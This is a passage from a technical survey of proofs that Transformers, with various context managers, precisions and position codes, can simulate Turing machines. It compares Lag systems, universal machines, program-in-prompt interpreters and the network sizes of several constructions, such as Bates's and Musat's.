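The network can undo this mixture exactly, because (e o₁ − o₂)/(e − 1) = u and (e o₂ − o₁)/(e − 1) = v. If the tokens are equal, both heads return u, and the formulas still hold. A feed-forward layer then uses one detector for each pair of tokens. Because only two tokens are visible, softmax works without scaling or rounding.

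### Two tokens per step

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini supply the rest of the proof in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They study Lag systems, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system matches the first N symbols of a string against its rules, appends the output of the matching rule and deletes the first symbol. In an (N, K) system, no rule outputs more than K symbols. Schuurmans et al. also prompted an existing language model to apply rules of this kind.

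Schuurmans and colleagues prove that (2, 1) systems can simulate any Turing machine that stays within the space of its input, and (2, 2) systems can simulate any Turing machine. The second output symbol lets the string grow. The simulation uses it only when the tape head reaches the marker at the end of the tape, and the system then outputs a blank cell followed by a new marker.

Cui and colleagues suggest a way to do the same with a Transformer that produces one token at a time. The context manager runs the Transformer twice on the same two tokens, putting a different control token in front each time, and removes only one token from the text. The table shows how much depends on the context manager when the Transformer's window and precision are fixed.

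| Context manager | Power of the system |
|---|---|
| replaces old tokens with a summary | at most constant memory |
| appends one token, removes one | memory proportional to the input |
| appends up to two tokens, removes one | any Turing machine |
| reads and writes an external memory | any Turing machine |

The Lag systems are slow because a rule reads only the first two symbols and replaces the first, a limit that also explains what a longer window provides. A symbol can change in response to its right neighbour but never its left. Moving the tape head left on a string of n symbols therefore takes 2n steps. To move it right, the system has to send signals left all the way round the string.

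One signal moves one place with each pass around the string, and a slower signal moves one place each time the fast one completes a circuit. When the slow signal arrives just to the right of the starting cell, the system has found the new position. This shift takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, or 980,201 for a string of 100 symbols. In Li and Wang's network, attention reads both the newest and oldest tokens, so the state can travel forward with the rotation, but the window must be as long as the queue.

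### One network with an unlimited window

Fixed numerical precision is an obstacle, as a fixed window is. Qiao and colleagues let the Transformer attend to its whole context, however long, but fix its precision at g decimal digits. They prove that such a network must fail on some machines by considering an input in which the same block occurs k times. The network uses rotary position codes, which are common in language models, and with g digits these codes repeat after some period P.

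For large k, the network gives the same answer for k and k + P copies of the block. Each added position has more than 10^(2g) counterparts among the earlier ones, with the same vector and the same relative position code. If the softmax exponential of an added position rounds to zero, that position has no effect. Otherwise the exponential is at least 10^(−g), so the exponentials of its counterparts sum to more than 10^g, the largest number in the format. The denominator then overflows with or without the added copies, and in this arithmetic every weight becomes zero. For a sum such as 1 + 1 + … + 1, the network's answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, because k and k + P copies have different sums.

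Qiao and colleagues state the theorem for machines that give a different output for each number of copies. But the argument works once k passes a threshold that doesn't depend on what follows the repeated block, so it also applies to the parentheses machine. For large k, the network can't distinguish k opening parentheses from k + P, so it gives the same output for both when k closing parentheses follow, although only the first string is balanced.

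With exact arithmetic, they prove a different limit for softmax. Changing any one token other than the last in a context of n tokens changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This is because the attention scores in a fixed network are bounded, so no single token can get much more than 1/n of the weight. In a long calculation, changing a single digit can change the result, so no fixed network can always keep the correct token ahead by a fixed margin. Whether exact arithmetic is enough without such a margin is still open.

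These theorems don't contradict the positive results. Jiang and colleagues multiply their scores by log n, so the scores are unbounded. Li and Wang use hard attention, and their position code changes with s and doesn't repeat within the window.

### Whether the window is part of the machine

Li and Wang have a serious reply to the objection that *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* describes a family of networks. They treat the position code as part of the architecture rather than as parameters. Running the same machine on more tape changes only the distance at which the code equals 2, which is given by an explicit formula. The weights and their precision stay the same.

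A Turing machine also gets its memory from outside its finite transition table. A Turing machine with a fixed amount of tape and a Transformer with a fixed window and no other memory are both no more powerful than a finite automaton. If the window counts as the tape, it is unreasonable to require its size to stay fixed.

The reply depends on the formula being simple, because a position code that could change freely with the input length could contain the answers. According to Li and Wang, one earlier proof of a similar result puts the entire circuit it simulates into the position code. Li and Wang's own position code contains only the number s.

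But Li and Wang's network needs even this number, s, before it generates its first token, whereas a Turing machine uses new cells as it reaches them. No procedure can compute a sufficient s for every program and input that halts, because it would solve the halting problem. With a bound on the tape, one could decide whether a program halts by running it until it halted, exceeded the bound or repeated a configuration. Li and Wang's slides for *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* list this dependence on a known bound as a weakness.

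Numbering positions from the start of the window would remove s from the code, but someone would still have to choose the length of the window. A program outside the network could begin with a short window and restart with one twice as long whenever the tape ran out. Though very simple, this program would be a context manager, so the universal system would be the network together with the program.

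The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the window, and the choice of its length, belong to the machine or to its tape. The answer changes little for someone who compiles a machine and knows how much tape a run needs, since the same weights work for every s. It matters for a deployed language model, because its maximum window is fixed. The context manager then has to supply any further memory, and how it does so sets the limit on what the system can compute.

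### Keeping the tape outside the network

In the second half of their paper, Qiao and colleagues accept this division. They define an agent as a system that repeatedly calls finite-precision Transformers, stores a string in an external memory and uses a few simple tools. They prove that such agents can reproduce every Turing machine on inputs of any length. The tools are the same for all machines and run in time proportional to the length of the memory.

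The memory contains the tape, with the state written just before the symbol under the tape head. In configuration 3 of the parentheses machine, the memory is `B [M] ( * E`. One call to a Transformer checks whether the machine has halted. A search tool then finds the state and returns it with the symbols on either side, which gives `B [M] (`. A second call applies the rule and produces `B * [R]`. A replacement tool swaps this in for `B [M] (`, so the memory becomes `B * [R] * E`.

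The call that checks for halting reads the whole memory, but only to detect whether certain tokens occur. The call that applies the rule receives just a few tokens, because the search tool has already found the tape head, so no Transformer has to look up a distant cell by its address. The Transformer that applies the rule uses one detector for each table entry, so its width is proportional to |Q| times |Γ|. The number of attention heads and the precision grow only as log |Q|, because the state is written in binary. None of these sizes depends on the running time or the tape. A run of T steps takes at most T + 1 rounds, and the memory grows with T because each round adds blanks at both ends.

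Qiao and colleagues also compared the two ways of working in trained models, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model solved the whole expression in a single response. In the other, it worked as an agent, choosing one operation at a time and computing the result, while tools copied the operands and replaced them in the stored expression. At 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it was sometimes no better, or worse, because each additional call is another chance for a mistake.

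Thirty operators are far too few to test a theorem about unlimited inputs, so the experiment measures the models' reliability, not what they can compute in principle. Across all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air solved 73% of the expressions alone and 83% as an agent. Of the agent's 216 errors, 90 were truncated or badly formatted responses, 66 were wrong calculations, and 60 were operations done in the wrong order.

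## Universal machines: fixed weights with the program supplied as data

The compilers described so far write each machine's transition table into the weights, so every new program needs a new network. If the designer compiles a universal Turing machine instead, the weights can stay the same, and the user writes each new program on the simulated tape, next to the input.

### A machine described on a tape

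Most universal machines are hard to follow because their designers made them as small as possible. *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (Margenstern, 2021) presents a larger one built for teaching. This machine has 87 states and 16 symbols, so its transition table has 1,392 entries. Its tape contains a work area, the simulated machine's rules and the simulated machine's tape, in that order, separated by the letter `S`.

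The description refers to symbols and states by number, in binary with the lowest digit first. Number 1 belongs to the blank. For the parentheses machine, let `E` be 1, `B` 2, `(` 3, `)` 4 and `*` 5, and number the states I, R, M, V, True and False from 1 to 6. The rule for reading `)` in state R, which writes `*`, moves left and enters M, then becomes

`Y101hL11`

`Y` marks the start of a rule, `101` is the number 5 for `*`, `L` is the move, and `11` is the number 3 for state M. The `h` pads all symbol codes to the same length, so a new symbol fits exactly over an old one. An `X` precedes each state's group of rules. On the described tape, each cell starts with `U`, except that `W` marks the cell under the tape head. In configuration 2, with the tape head on cell 2, the tape `B()E` becomes

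`U01hhU11hhW001hU1hhh`

Another `W` replaces the `X` in front of the current state's rules. To get from configuration 2 to configuration 3, the universal machine does the following:

1. It copies the digits `001` from the marked cell into the work area and converts them into four marks.
2. It crosses off one mark for each `Y` in state R's group, which leads it to the fourth rule.
3. It copies `101h` from that rule over `001h` in the cell, one digit at a time.
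4. It reads `L` and moves the cell's `W` one cell to the left.
5. It converts the state number `11` into three marks, counts three `X`s from the start of the rules, and puts the other `W` there.

The universal machine counts with marks because its 87 states can't store arbitrarily large state numbers. For every mark or digit, its tape head moves to another region and back. Margenstern used it to simulate a machine with 9 states and 5 symbols that adds two numbers. Simulating the adding machine's 106 steps took 1,143,717 steps including the initial set-up, or about 10,800 per simulated step.

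### How small a universal machine can be

Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how few states and symbols a universal machine needs. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, list the machines that researchers have found since. These are some of the smallest:

| States | Symbols | Table entries | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 48 | Rogozhin |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | Neary and Woods |
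| 10 | 3 | 30 | Rogozhin |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | Neary and Woods |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | Neary and Woods |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | Rogozhin |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | Rogozhin |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | Kudlek and Rogozhin |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | Rogozhin |

Two of these machines have only 24 entries, fewer than the parentheses machine's 30. With one detector per entry, 24 hidden units can therefore hold the transition table of a machine that can compute anything computable.

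Such a small table can't hold the five-part procedure above, so these machines simulate something simpler than a Turing machine. Rogozhin's machines simulate 2-tag systems, which are closely related to the Lag systems in the previous section. A 2-tag system reads the first symbol of a string, appends the symbols given by its rule for that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols. To run a Turing machine this way, a programmer translates it into a 2-tag system and then writes that system's rules on the tape.

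The slowdown comes from the translation into a 2-tag system. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky's original translation wrote the tape's contents in unary, as a string of identical symbols, so thirty binary cells could require about a billion symbols. For forty years, the smallest universal machines therefore seemed to be exponentially slow. Woods and Neary, in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, then found a translation that simulates t steps of a Turing machine in O(t⁴ log² t) steps of a 2-tag system.

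According to Neary and Woods, the small 2-tag machines also take O(t⁴ log² t) steps in total. Their own machines with two, three and four symbols run a variant of tag systems and take O(t⁶). Somewhat larger universal machines simulate Turing machines directly and take only O(t²). For t = 1,000, t² is 10⁶ and t⁶ is 10¹⁸. These upper bounds omit constant factors, and nobody has proved that a small table must be slow.

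The record sizes also depend on what counts as a universal machine. If the unused tape may contain a repeating pattern instead of blanks, 2 states and 4 symbols are enough. The pattern then holds part of the program, and a compiled network would have to fill each new cell with the pattern's next symbol. These machines also never halt. Requiring the machine to be reversible, so that every configuration has at most one possible predecessor, increases the record sizes. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) gives 600 symbols for the smallest known universal reversible machine with three states, while the ordinary three-state machine in the table has 9.

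### A program in the prompt

A universal Turing machine spends most of its time moving its head between rules and data. Attention can reach any position in one lookup, so a Transformer that works as an interpreter can avoid this movement. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed such an interpreter as a single finite network. For every computable function, there is a prompt that makes the network compute it on inputs of any length.

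They point out that compiling a known universal Turing machine would prove the same thing, but the resulting network would be cumbersome. Their prompts instead contain a list of instructions, in the style of Hao Wang's 1957 model. *Wang's B machines are efficiently universal* (Neary, Woods and colleagues, 2013) showed that Wang's model simulates Turing machines in polynomial time. The paper also analysed an electromechanical machine by Hasenjaeger that runs Wang's programs with four states, two symbols and a separate tape for the program.

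Qiu and colleagues extend the model to two tapes, A and B, and call the result a two-tape Post–Turing machine. Each cell holds 0 or 1. An instruction can move one tape head left or right, write 0 or 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given digit. Otherwise the program continues with the next instruction, so the position in the instruction list serves as the machine's state.

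A Turing machine can have any number of states, but a prompt has to use a fixed vocabulary. The network's vocabulary has 23 tokens. Each move or write is one token, such as `AR` for "move right on tape A". A jump needs a target, and the prompt gives it as a distance in unary, with one `+` or `-` for each instruction to skip. Here is a program that moves right on tape A until it finds a 0:

`AR A? - @ #`

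`A?` jumps if the cell on tape A holds 1, `-` means one instruction back, `@` ends the jump, and `#` halts. Starting at the left end of a tape that contains 110, the network appends these tokens:

| Instruction | Cell afterwards | Tokens appended | Program pointer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AR` | 1 | `AR` | 1 |
| `A?` | 1 | `= - @` | 0 |
| `AR` | 0 | `AR` | 1 |
| `A?` | 0 | `/` | 2 |

The sign `=` records a jump, and `/` records a jump whose condition failed. The pointer is the number of the next instruction, counting from 0. The pointer is now 2, so the network halts.

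The network computes the pointer from the log with averages and layer normalization, since no token contains it. Merrill and Sabharwal's network computes a tape head's address in much the same way. Each `/`, `+` or ordinary instruction adds 1 to the pointer, and each `-` subtracts 1. Attention numbers the instructions in the prompt by counting how many start before each position, and a further lookup finds the instruction whose number equals the pointer. The program works like a read-only tape with the pointer as its tape head.

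The network writes each jump over several generation steps. During those steps, it keeps the pointer from the start of the jump and uses a second number to track its place within the jump. If it updated the pointer after each `-`, it would leave the jump before finishing it. The network gets the current tape cells from the log of writes, using 0 for any cell that the program hasn't written.

The input is also supplied as a log. A fixed conversion program produces the log that an imaginary program would leave by writing the input onto tape A. The digits 0 and 1 become 10 and 11, which leaves 00 for the blank. The log entries would advance the pointer, so the conversion ends with a jump back to instruction 0. For the input 01, the log contains 11 tokens of moves and writes, followed by a jump of 13 tokens.

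Qiu and colleagues translate a two-tape Turing machine with binary tapes and K states besides the halting state into 27K + 1 instructions. Each state gets three jumps that test the two current cells, and six instructions for each of the four possible results. The first four of these six write and move on both tapes. The last two jump to the next state under opposite conditions, so one of them always succeeds.

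The network can therefore reproduce t steps of a two-tape machine in O(t) generation steps. A machine with more tapes takes O(t log t) generation steps, because two tapes can simulate any number of tapes with that overhead, as Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966. The numbers need O(log(n + t)) bits for an input of length n. The weights take only the values 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3.

The constant in the O(t) bound depends on the program. A machine with 100 states has 2,701 instructions, and a jump from the first state's instructions to the last state's takes almost 2,700 tokens. The unary distances can also make the prompt longer than a million tokens, since each state has eight state-changing jumps and each jump may need thousands of signs. Binary distances would shorten both the prompt and the log, but the network would need extra layers to decode them.

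The construction also uses parts that standard Transformers lack. Small ReLU networks compute the queries, keys and values, and one lookup caps its scores at 2. Hard attention must separate scores that may differ by only about 1/I⁵ in a context of I tokens. To compare two numbers, the network divides their difference by its absolute value, which turns any difference into 1 or −1. Even a tiny rounding error would become 1 or −1, so Qiu and colleagues assume extra digits that comparisons ignore. They leave open whether training could produce such a network.

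### A program in a block of weights

A network can also store the program in a block of its feed-forward weights, as in Musat's construction. It copies the program into the context at the start of the run and interprets it there. The interpreter is a compiled Turing machine in the one-cell-per-position layout, and its weights are the same for every program.

The block is a matrix W with b rows and b columns. Taking 1 as the stored value, each entry is 0 or 1. A feed-forward layer normally uses all its weights at once, so the network needs a way to read a single one. Musat adds two one-hot codes to the vector at the first position, a row pointer r and a column pointer c, and one hidden unit for each row:

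aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + rᵢ − 1).

The sum picks out row i's entry in the current column, so the unit is an AND gate for "the entry is 1" and "this is the current row". Adding up all the units gives the entry at the two pointers. For a block with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the reader works as follows:

| Pass | Row | Column | a₁ | a₂ | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
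| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row 2 also has a 1 in column 1, but its pointer coordinate is 0 in the first pass, so the unit computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Other hidden units move the column pointer one place on every pass and the row pointer whenever the column pointer wraps around. After the last row, the 1 in the row pointer moves into a completion flag. The reader needs 2b + 3 coordinates, 3b + 1 hidden units and b² passes.

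While the reader works, the simulated tape head stays on the first cell in a special waiting state. The attention head that looks up the cell under the tape head now also carries the latest bit from there to every position. Only the last position accepts it, through the detectors

B₁ = ReLU(last + bit − 1) and B₀ = ReLU(last + (valid − bit) − 1),

where "last" is 1 only at the right end of the context. The coordinate "valid" is 1 when the reader has delivered something. Without it, the network couldn't distinguish a stored 0 from no bit at all. Each pass appends a new blank position, so successive bits land in successive cells, after the input and a separating symbol.

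When the completion flag arrives, the detector ReLU(waiting + flag − 1) replaces the waiting state with the interpreter's starting state. The last bit reaches the tape in the same pass. From then on the reader has no effect, and the network runs as if it had received the program with its input.

Musat encodes the program in the locations of the 1s in a block of mostly zeros, which the interpreter still has to decode. This encoding needs fewer non-zero weights but makes the block larger than the program. For a program of n bits, the block has b rows and b columns, where b is about n/(log₂ n)². A million-bit program needs a block with 2,518 rows and columns, so the reader has 5,039 coordinates and 7,555 hidden units. Loading the program takes 6.3 million passes and fills as many positions, all of which every later pass has to process.

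### A program in the input embedding

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) puts the program in the embedding, the matrix that turns each input token into a vector, and keeps all other weights fixed. Its universal transformer, unrelated to an earlier looped architecture of that name, simulates other Transformers instead of Turing machines. It has the same number of layers and attention heads per layer as its targets, so it corresponds to a single forward pass and can't run a Turing machine without further generation steps.

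The basic version covers attention-only Transformers. Once the attention weights are known, such a network only multiplies its vectors by matrices and adds the results, so the designer can multiply the target's matrices in advance and store the products in separate blocks of the embedding. With one attention head per layer, one block holds what the first layer needs for its queries and keys. The next holds what the second layer needs, including the effect of the first layer's value matrix, and so on up to the output. The fixed weights are all 0 or 1 and only select the right block at each layer.

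With several attention heads per layer, information can take a different route through the heads at every layer. Each route multiplies different matrices and needs its own block, so L layers need Hᴸ blocks for the output alone. The width that Liu and colleagues require is

2dH(Hᴸ − 1)/(H − 1) + Hᴸd_in for H > 1,

where d is the size of each query and d_in the size of the target's input vectors. Two attention heads, four layers and d = d_in = 30 give 2,280 coordinates. With twelve attention heads and twelve layers, Hᴸ alone is about nine trillion. With a single attention head per layer, the width grows only in proportion to L.

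In a network this wide, the fixed weights can be random. Liu and colleagues prove that weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, are universal with probability 1. The embedding must then satisfy a system of linear equations, which has a solution unless the random matrices satisfy certain exact algebraic relations, and the probability of that is zero. This result assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, an unlucky draw can magnify errors even though a solution exists.

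They also prove that any design that reproduces the target's attention weights needs exponential width, with at least H^(L/2) coordinates even if the target's input vectors have only one. It remains an open question whether a universal network that computes the same outputs with different attention weights could be narrower.

An extension covers residual connections and gated feed-forward layers without bias terms. A gated ReLU unit works like the detectors in a compiled machine if the weighted sum that multiplies it is a constant 1. The embedding could therefore describe a compiled network in principle, but the width grows as (2Hr)ᴸ(d_in + d), where r is the number of hidden units per layer and H is the number of attention heads, counting the residual connection as one more. For three layers with three attention heads and 100 hidden units each, (2Hr)ᴸ is already 512 million. Layer normalization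 with arbitrary learned scales and offsets breaks the result, because a fixed network can't reproduce them through its embedding.

Liu and colleagues trained only the embedding and the output matrix and kept all other weights fixed. On strings of up to 60 parentheses, a two-layer attention-only network with 1,024 coordinates learned to recognise balanced strings with 100% accuracy using the designed weights and 94.4% using random ones. On harder tasks that chain one to four lookups, the same kind of network reached only 29% to 39%, compared with 20% for guessing. The theorem guarantees that a suitable embedding exists, but training often failed to find one in the attention-only networks. Adding residual connections and layer normalization raised accuracy on the harder tasks to 100% for the designed weights and 86% to 96% for random ones, though the theorem doesn't cover layer normalization.

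### What constant weights cost

For a small program, a universal network can be larger than a network compiled for that program alone. Margenstern's adding machine has 45 table entries, while his universal machine has 1,392. The universal network is smaller only for programs with more than 1,392 entries. Compiling a program with a million entries directly would take a million detectors, but the universal network's feed-forward layer would stay the same.

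Because the weights are fixed, the context has to hold the program. If the network keeps its tape as a log, the context also grows with each step the machine takes. The adding machine's 106 steps leave 106 entries when compiled directly and more than 1.1 million when run through the universal machine. An attention head that compares each step with the whole log makes about 5,600 comparisons in the direct version and 6.5 × 10¹¹ in the universal one. If the network keeps its tape as a queue, the context grows only by the length of the program, but the network has to rotate the program along with the data at every step.

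Most of this slowdown comes from the choice of universal machine. Hennie and Stearns gave a universal Turing machine that simulates t steps in O(t log t) time, and Qiu and colleagues match that bound with a network that uses attention to find instructions. Direct compilation is better for a single long-running program because it needs neither the description nor the interpreter. A universal network makes more sense when the programs change often, or when a program's table is too large for a feed-forward layer.

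## Which sizes depend on the machine, the running time or neither

The sizes of a compiled network are its width, its numbers of hidden units, layers and attention heads, its precision, its context window and its number of passes. Some grow with the machine's table, some grow with the running time T or the number of tape cells s, and some are the designer's choice. Two networks for the parentheses machine are small enough that their coordinates can be counted one by one.

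### The 59 coordinates in Bates's network

Bates compiles the parentheses machine for up to T = 100 steps, so step numbers and addresses have w = ⌈log₂ 100⌉ = 7 binary digits. The width is 6 + 2·5 + 3·7 + 22 = 59. Bates gives the 22 scratch coordinates only as a total, but the sizes in the proof by Wei and colleagues account for them. They fill the last four rows here:

| Content | Coordinates | In the example |
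|---|---|---|
| current state | one per state | 6 |
| symbol read and symbol written | two per symbol | 10 |
| step number, old address, new address | 3w | 21 |
| symbol found in the log and symbol found in the input | two per symbol | 10 |
| step number found by the search | w | 7 |
| lookup flags | always 3 | 3 |
| direction of the move | always 2 | 2 |

The width is therefore |Q| + 4|Γ| + 4w + 5. Increasing T from 100 to a million steps raises w to 20 and the width from 59 to 111. Keeping T at 100 but using a thousand states raises the width to 1,053. The running time affects the width much less than the number of states does because the width grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

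The hidden layer that holds the transition table has 59 copying units and 30 detectors. The number of detectors depends only on the machine, but the number of copying units depends on everything that affects the width, so even this layer grows slightly with T.

A longer running time also adds layers. The log lookup takes w + 2 attention layers and reading the input takes one more, for a total of 10 for 100 steps and 23 for a million. Bates's adder has one full adder per digit, each with eight ReLU layers, so it has 56 layers for 100 steps and 160 for a million. The adder's depth is a design choice, since a network can add 1 without passing a carry from digit to digit.

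Two of the four w-digit slices hold step numbers, and the other two hold addresses, which only have to distinguish tape cells. If a machine spends a million steps on ten cells, four digits per address would be enough, and the four slices would need 48 coordinates instead of 80. Bates uses w digits for all four slices, so the user has to supply only a time limit.

### The 51 coordinates in Musat's network

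Musat stores one tape cell per position and needs no addresses. Let Σ be the alphabet for input and output, which here contains just the two parentheses. The coordinates are:

- 11 for the cell's own symbol and state
- 33 for the three buffers, which hold copies of a symbol and a state from the left neighbour, the right neighbour and the cell under the tape head
- 2 for output symbols
- 5 single coordinates: the constant 1, the two end markers, the tape-head bit and the halting signal

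The total is 4(|Q| + |Γ|) + |Σ| + 5 = 44 + 2 + 5 = 51, and neither T nor s appears in it.

The hidden layer has 4|Q||Γ| = 120 detectors. It also has 44 clearing units, one for each coordinate that must not carry over to the next pass: 6 for the state, 33 for the buffers, 2 for output symbols, and 3 for the tape-head bit, the right-end marker and the halting signal. The seven coordinates without a clearing unit are five for the cell's own symbol, one for the constant and one for the left-end marker, which accounts for all 51 coordinates.

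For this machine, Musat's vectors are narrower than Bates's whenever T is above 32. For machines with many states, Bates's vectors are narrower, because Musat stores four copies of the state code. With a thousand states, Musat's network has 4,027 coordinates and 20,000 detectors, while Bates's has 1,053 coordinates and 5,000 detectors for T = 100.

By Musat's formula, the parentheses machine has 23,928 weights in total if the position bias covers one neighbour on each side. The two feed-forward matrices contain 16,728 of these. The number of weights in each matrix is the width times the number of hidden units, so doubling the number of states in a large machine roughly quadruples it.

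### Six constructions side by side

The table below gives some sizes as exact numbers and the rest as orders of growth. The input has m symbols. For the SUBLEQ network of Giannou and colleagues, n is the context length and N is the number of bits per stored number.

| Construction | Width | Layers | Precision | Context window | Passes per machine step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | states + symbols | 1 encoder, 3 decoder | log T | m + T | 1 |
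| Wei and colleagues | states + symbols + log T | log T | constant or log log T | m + T | 1 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant for a given machine | constant | log T | m + T | 1 |
| Giannou and colleagues | log n + N | 9 in the preprint, 10 in the published version | log n | n | 1 per SUBLEQ instruction |
| Li and Wang | log of states + symbols | 1 | constant | s | about s |
| Musat | 4 × (states + symbols) + output symbols + 5 | 1 | constant | m + 2 + T | 1 |

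The states and symbols in Li and Wang's row are those of the Post machine, which has more of both than the Turing machine it simulates. The SUBLEQ network's width doesn't depend on the program because the program is in the context. The precision listed for this network comes from Cui and colleagues. If N is about log n, that precision is consistent with the network's adder, which produces sums slightly longer than N bits.

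Published tables often don't show how these sizes depend on the machine. The comparison in Li and Wang's later paper lists an embedding dimension of O(1) for several constructions, which means only that the dimension doesn't grow with the input or the running time. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* uses a different symbol for bounds whose constant depends on the machine. In its log construction, the number of layers and the length of queries and keys grow as log T, with the same constant for every machine. The width, the length of the values and the size of the hidden layer also grow as log T, but with a constant that depends on the machine.

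### Two apparent conflicts over Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues' theorem requires a width on the order of |Q||Γ| + log T, but their proof stores only |Q| + 2|Γ| + 3w coordinates plus scratch space. These differ because the theorem uses a single number for the width of every layer, including the hidden layers. The widest layer holds the transition table and has 89 units in Bates's example. Bates's paper gives O(|Q||Γ| + log t) in a comparison table and O(|Q| + |Γ| + log T) for the vector itself. The second is the width as defined earlier for Transformers, and the product |Q||Γ| in the first comes from the hidden units.

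The sources also disagree about precision. Wei and colleagues say that their construction needs log log T bits, while Bates lists the precision as O(1). The stored vectors other than the null key contain only 0s and 1s, so constant precision is enough for them. The null key has to score just below a full match, so one of its entries is a whole number that grows with the length of the codes, up to 2w − 1. For T = 100 this is 13, which takes four bits, and for a million steps it is 39, which takes six.

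A designer could spread that entry over 2w − 1 coordinates that each equal 1. All the weights would then have constant precision, but the attention scores would still be sums of up to 2w. The conflict therefore depends on which numbers one counts. It makes little practical difference, because eight bits are enough for the null key in a run of 10³⁸ steps.

The low-precision softmax construction has a similar exception. Its stored vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, but attention weights can be very small when attention is spread over many positions. In floating-point format, the number of significant digits can stay constant, but the exponent needs about log log T bits.

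### Where the logarithm of the running time comes from

The constructions by Pérez et al. and by Merrill and Sabharwal have constant width and a constant number of layers but need log T bits of precision. The construction by Wei et al. uses low precision but needs log T coordinates. Either the precision or the width must grow with T if every log entry has its own number. A vector of d coordinates with p bits each can take at most 2^(dp) values, so dp must be at least log₂ T.

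Wei and colleagues use log T search layers, rather than one, to keep the scores small. One layer could find the latest write if the query gave the binary digits of the step number the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. The score would then include the step number itself, and a larger weight on the address would rule out entries for other cells. But over a million steps the scores would reach the millions, so computing them would take about log T bits.

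Neither Musat nor Li and Wang number the positions. Musat's attention heads look at neighbours or at a marked cell, and Li and Wang's attention head looks back a fixed distance. The running time therefore doesn't affect the vectors or weights in either construction. The logarithm comes from searching a numbered log, which simulating a long run doesn't require.

A network that periodically replaces its log with a summary is an intermediate case. Position numbers restart after each summary, so *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* can replace log T with log s in the width, the number of layers and the precision, where T is the number of steps and s is the number of tape cells. For 10¹² steps on a thousand cells, log₂ T is about 40 and log₂ s is about 10.

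Width and depth don't always show how large a network is. The same paper counts O((log T)³) parameters for its own log construction, which has about log T layers with matrices of about log T by log T. The circuit-based construction mentioned earlier has constant depth and a width of only log T, but it has more parameters, O(T (log T)²), when the count includes the position codes that store a description of the problem.

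### How much context a run needs

A full log and Musat's context both grow with T, but the queue construction needs a window proportional only to s. Li and Wang cite Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that any multi-tape machine that runs for t steps can be simulated in O(√(t log t)) cells of memory. For 10¹² steps, √(t log₂ t) is about six million, so a queue network could replace a log of a trillion entries with a window of around that length, apart from a constant factor. The run would be far longer, though, because the simulation repeats much of the work to save memory.

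Lengthening the context window does not change the weights of Li and Wang's network. In the networks that number their positions, a longer window requires longer position codes, so the width also depends on memory or running time.

### What the states and symbols require

One-hot codes are optional. For a thousand states and T = 100, a binary state code would reduce the width of Bates's layout from 1,053 to 63, but the layout would still need 5,000 detectors.

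Li and Wang's layout shows the same contrast on the parentheses machine. The Post machine in the earlier section had 90 states and 10 symbols. With a seven-digit state code and one-hot symbols, each vector needs 7 + 2·10 + 2 = 29 coordinates, about half as many as in Bates's network. But the table has 900 entries, so the hidden layer needs 900 detectors instead of 30.

If one vector has to carry the state to the next step, its d coordinates of p bits each can distinguish |Q| states only if dp is at least log₂ |Q|, by the same counting argument as for log entries. At fixed precision, the width d must therefore grow at least as fast as log |Q|. With enough precision, it can stay constant, as in the ReLU network of width 3 from *Iterated Narrow Networks*. A one-hot code, which uses |Q| coordinates, is therefore never required.

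Not all |Q||Γ| detectors are necessary either. Bates creates one for every pair of state and symbol, including the 19 pairs in the example that have no rule. Eleven detectors would be enough for the example, one per rule. Musat's factor of four comes from letting neighbouring cells recognise the same rule separately.

### Attention heads

Li and Wang's single-layer network has one attention head and Musat's has three. A larger table, a longer run or more tape would not change either number.

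However, more attention heads can make the simulation faster. In the version with several queues, Li and Wang let K be the number of attention heads times the number of layers and k the number of tapes. Simulating one machine step then takes O(s^(6k/K)) generation steps. For one tape, K = 6 gives an exponent of 1, which is no better than a single queue, while K = 12 reduces the number of generation steps to O(√s). The designer can choose K freely, but a larger K requires wider vectors and a larger vocabulary.

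### What a universal machine makes constant

Compiling a universal machine fixes |Q| and |Γ| for all programs. Every size that depends only on these two numbers becomes a constant, while sizes that depend on T or s can still vary. Margenstern's adding machine, with 9 states and 5 symbols, and his universal machine, with 87 states and 16 symbols, show the difference. In Bates's layout the sizes are:

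| Size | Adding machine compiled directly | Universal machine running it | What changes for another program on the universal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| state and symbol coordinates | 29 | 151 | nothing |
| step-number and address coordinates | 28 | 84 | 4 more each time T doubles |
| flags and direction | 5 | 5 | nothing |
| total width | 62 | 240 | grows only with log T |
| detectors | 45 | 1,392 | nothing |
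| self-attention layers | 9 | 23 | 1 more each time T doubles |
| log entries | 106 | 1,143,717 | grows with T |

A larger program takes up more of the tape and takes longer to search, so its size now affects s and T instead of the number of detectors. In Bates's layout, program size therefore still slightly affects the width and the number of layers. In Musat's layout and in Li and Wang's, the weight matrices are the same for every program and run, and only the context and the number of passes grow.

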